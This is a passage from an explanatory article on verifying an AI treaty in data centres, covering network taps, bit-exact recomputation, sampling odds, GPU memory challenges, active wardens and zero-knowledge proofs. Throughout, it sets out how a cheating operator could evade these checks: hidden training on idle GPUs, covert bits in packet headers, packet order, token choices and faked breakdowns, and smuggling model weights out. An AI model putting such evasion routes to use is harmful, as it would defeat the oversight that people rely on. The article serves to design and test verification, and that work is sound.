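One small leak remains. The verifier's computer in the sealed room could deliberately produce a mismatch whenever a secret bit was 1, and the missing result would reveal that bit. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key this way would take 256 checks, about half of which would end in a mismatch. Cankaya proposes that the two states agree on a maximum number of mismatches and investigate if it is exceeded.

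The scheme assumes that each state has processors it trusts. Under Cankaya's rule, a state should distrust any chip that it did not manufacture and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. A country without a chip industry could not take part under this rule. Cankaya expects that even a country with one would need years to secure the supply of some parts, such as the processors that turn light into bits.

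### A fast chip that doesn't know the answer

Comparing two hashes takes very little computing, so a small, simple chip can do it. Rerunning a large model needs GPUs, which are too complex for even their home state to check fully. Cankaya therefore splits the job between a small trusted computer and a fast untrusted one.

In the translation example, the trusted computer sends the GPU the letter and the model but not the recorded translation. It then compares the GPU's translation with the recorded one. Because a rigged GPU has no recorded translation to copy, it has to translate the letter to produce a match.

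This protection fails if the answer reaches the GPU by another route. A Chinese verifier checking an American data centre might have to use NVIDIA GPUs, and the American prover supplies the inputs. If the prover hid the expected translation in the wording of the letter, a rigged GPU could extract it. The verifier could repeat some of the checks on another supplier's chip, because that chip would not be rigged to extract the hidden translation.

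### Repeating the work exactly

All of this depends on getting exactly the same output twice, which many engineers regard as impractical for AI. The difficulty is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, ending at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

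A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing together. The order affects rounding, and small rounding differences can change which word the model outputs. If the verifier accepts near matches for this reason, the prover can hide deviations small enough to be accepted.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Unmodified AI software on rented NVIDIA GPUs gave results identical to the last bit whenever the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together) were the same. This held for two cards of the same model at different cloud companies. Only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one number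 per step.

The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets different parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A treaty could ban such software from declared data centres.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in one test of the model's most complicated component. A verifier with such a program could repeat the prover's work without owning an NVIDIA GPU, which would also avoid the problem of a rigged GPU.

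The emulator does not yet cover chips from other makers or the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, although mixture-of-experts models also gave repeatable results on real GPUs. The tests did not include training, where the order of addition varies more often. Software that fixes the order exists for training too, and some leading developers already prefer it.

The prover would also have to record the random numbers the software uses to choose between likely words. If the prover could pick these numbers freely, it could encode a message in the model's wording, so the two states would need to generate them together.

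### How many checks are enough

Repeating all of the prover's work would take a second data centre, but the verifier needs only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, each random check misses them with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* checks miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 300 random checks and a violation rate of 1 per cent, the probability that at least one check lands on a violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1 per cent. With 3,000 checks and a rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 95.0 per cent.

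| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

As with a sample of chips, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total, so 3,000 checks work as well on ten billion requests as on ten million. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. A GPU performing 10^15 operations a second would need about an hour. Emulating the GPU would take about three server processors a day, and imitating its rounding as well would take at least ten times as many.

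Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. If one request in ten million helps to design a weapon, 3,000 checks have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including such a request. The method suits a treaty that limits large-scale activity, such as running an unapproved model for many users.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. Recomputation is good at revealing that the wrong model was run, but deciding whether an approved model helped with something forbidden takes judgement, probably by another AI system. If that system missed half of all forbidden uses, the 95.0 per cent in the second example would fall to about 78 per cent.

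### Work that sends nothing out

Random checks can find false records, but a hidden training run may leave no record at all. In the earlier example, a prover set aside 100 of its 10,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could train a model for months without sending anything through the tap, and every record the verifier sampled would be accurate. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this. Taps at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, not to prevent the work directly.

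To detect the work itself, the verifier needs to know how busy the chips are. Exact recomputation helps a little, because if the prover slips secret requests into a batch, the batch size changes, and so does the rounding of the declared answers. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and that the effect disappeared when a model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software gives the same result for every batch size. This makes recomputation easier but hides the extra requests, so a treaty might have to forbid such software.

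The verifier can also use a memory challenge, which starts by filling a chip's memory with random data. Later, at an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a query that the chip can answer quickly only if the data are still there. Random data can't be compressed, so memory that holds them has no room for a hidden model.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this on an NVIDIA H100 without relying on its enclave. They put 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory and sent challenges at random times. When they moved the data to the server's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, which is easy to measure even over a network. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU pushed out some of the random data and caused a detectable delay.

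The test used little power and barely slowed smaller models, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory, so it would suit chips that the prover declares idle or spare better than chips that are serving large models. The researchers also tried sending the GPU a steady stream of mathematical puzzles. Other work on the GPU measurably slowed its answers, but the puzzles used a lot of power and slowed the legitimate work.

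Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their method would raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and they don't present it as proof of what a chip computed. They also acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test. A prover with 10,000 identical GPUs could easily arrange this, so the verifier would have to challenge all the idle chips at the same time.

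### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

If the hidden training run succeeds, the prover has to get the model out or use it on site. A trillion-byte model sent as an ordinary file would be obvious, but the prover could send it in small pieces hidden in permitted traffic.

Every packet has a header with fields that the sender can fill in fairly freely. One of them, the port number, can carry about 15 hidden bits per connection. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device called an active warden that overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one state chose the numbers, it could use them to send messages, so the two states choose them together by a coin-flip protocol. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's and then reveals it, so neither can steer the result. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the warden uses 1100, which has a 1 wherever the two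 differ.

The order of packets can also carry a message. Ten packets can leave in about 3.6 million orders, enough to encode 21 bits. The warden therefore sends packets at a fixed rate and in a fixed order.

The model's own words are harder to control. If recomputation tolerates small differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover can still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 2 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out the trillion-byte model in about 46 days. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs could do it in less than three days. Exact recomputation would close this channel for every answer the verifier checked, so random checks would make large-scale smuggling risky.

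A prover could also leak data by faking breakdowns. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it breaks off can encode about 13 bits. At the failure rate Meta reported for one large training run, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have about five interruptions a day, so the prover could leak about 62 bits a day without exceeding the normal rate. That is far too slow to leak a model, but a 256-bit key would take only about four days.

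The design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Users can write anything in their requests, so the prover can always use requests to send instructions to a hidden program.

### Links that bypass the tap

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists what tapped traffic could prove, including that only approved models are in use and that an evaluation tested the real model, not a decoy. These proofs lose much of their value if the prover can communicate with its servers without going through the taps. It could use an overlooked cable, install a radio transmitter, or vary the servers' power consumption and read the pattern outside the building.

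Guards, wiring inspections and sensors would have to prevent this, as in the scheme with commercial enclaves. Radio jamming and filters on the power lines would also help. A slow leak is less of a concern for theft of a model than for secret use of one. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to copy out, but the same leak would carry about 11 million characters of text a day, or several thousand pages. That is easily enough to send out the results of weapons research done with a hidden model inside the building.

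The sealed room needs even stricter protection, because it holds model weights and users' data together with computers the verifier built. It is much smaller than a data centre, though, so the two states could guard it more closely.

Taps and guards don't help if the verifier doesn't know a data centre exists. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of scope. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers can increasingly train a model across many sites too small to attract attention. The chips are easier to track because few factories make them, but those sold before the treaty would still be hard to find.

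### Faults that look like cheating

Even an honest prover will fail some checks, for instance when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails by accident, it will see a false alarm about every three days.

Cankaya does not settle how the two states would determine whether an alarm came from error or malice. Repeating a failed check would remove errors made in the sealed room. The verifier could then check more records from the same server and hour. A faulty chip would probably produce many small, similar errors, while a different model would give consistently different answers. The prover could also cause similar differences by accidentally recording the wrong software version, in which case the verifier could try neighbouring versions to see whether one fits.

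### Proofs instead of a sealed room

The sealed room is the hardest part to build, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart called the mutually trusted computing needed for such checks "a tall order". Cankaya's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let the prover show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing either, and the verifier could check the proof in its own country.

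These proofs still take a lot of computing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an eight-GPU server takes to read the same prompt. Sampling makes this overhead manageable. Even if each proof took 100 times as much computing as the request itself, proving one request in a million would add only about 0.01 per cent to the prover's computing.

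A bigger difficulty is that such systems prove the computation of a simplified model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. Its answer may differ slightly from the one that passed through the tap, so the hashes might not match. Until the proofs cover the model that ran, the verifier would again have to accept near matches.

### Giving up on shared chips

Cankaya argues against a shared chip partly because nobody can prove that a complex chip is uncompromised. Even a perfect security chip would depend on other complicated parts, such as the processor that turns light from a fibre into bits. New AI chips also take years to design and distribute, whereas Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the data centres' cost and ideally less than 1 per cent. Separate devices from each state would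 also make cheating harder, because a prover would have to defeat the verifier's tap and make it produce hashes that pass later checks.

One argument for enclaves is that they already exist on many leading AI chips, while the network system does not exist. Harack and colleagues, who proposed both approaches, thought the enclave version could spread quickly, but that the network version still had many open questions about difficulty, cost and time. Customers and researchers have also tested enclaves for years, and attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop show a verifier some of what it has to guard against. The lack of published attacks on Cankaya's tap doesn't show that it is secure, because nobody has built a complete one to test.

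Most of the parts are ordinary. Stock exchanges already use taps to record every trade, and researchers have built active wardens that keep up with 100-gigabit links. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one mid-priced programmable chip could hash about 410 gigabits a second, more than ten times the traffic in the 10,000-GPU example. Their Python simulation of the warden processed only about 39 megabits a second, and they have not yet tested the design in hardware.

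Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people working on the problem have mostly agreed on a minimum version of this approach, which adds devices outside the AI chips and uses a separate group of computers for checking.

Enclaves and taps both depend on guards, inspected wiring and a secure place to open the records, so states could begin with enclaves and add taps later. Taps would matter most for checking the prover's honesty, where a stolen attestation key does the greatest harm.

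Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It could need only one AI server, one network tap and one server for the checks. Specialists would then have to attack it, as they have attacked enclaves.
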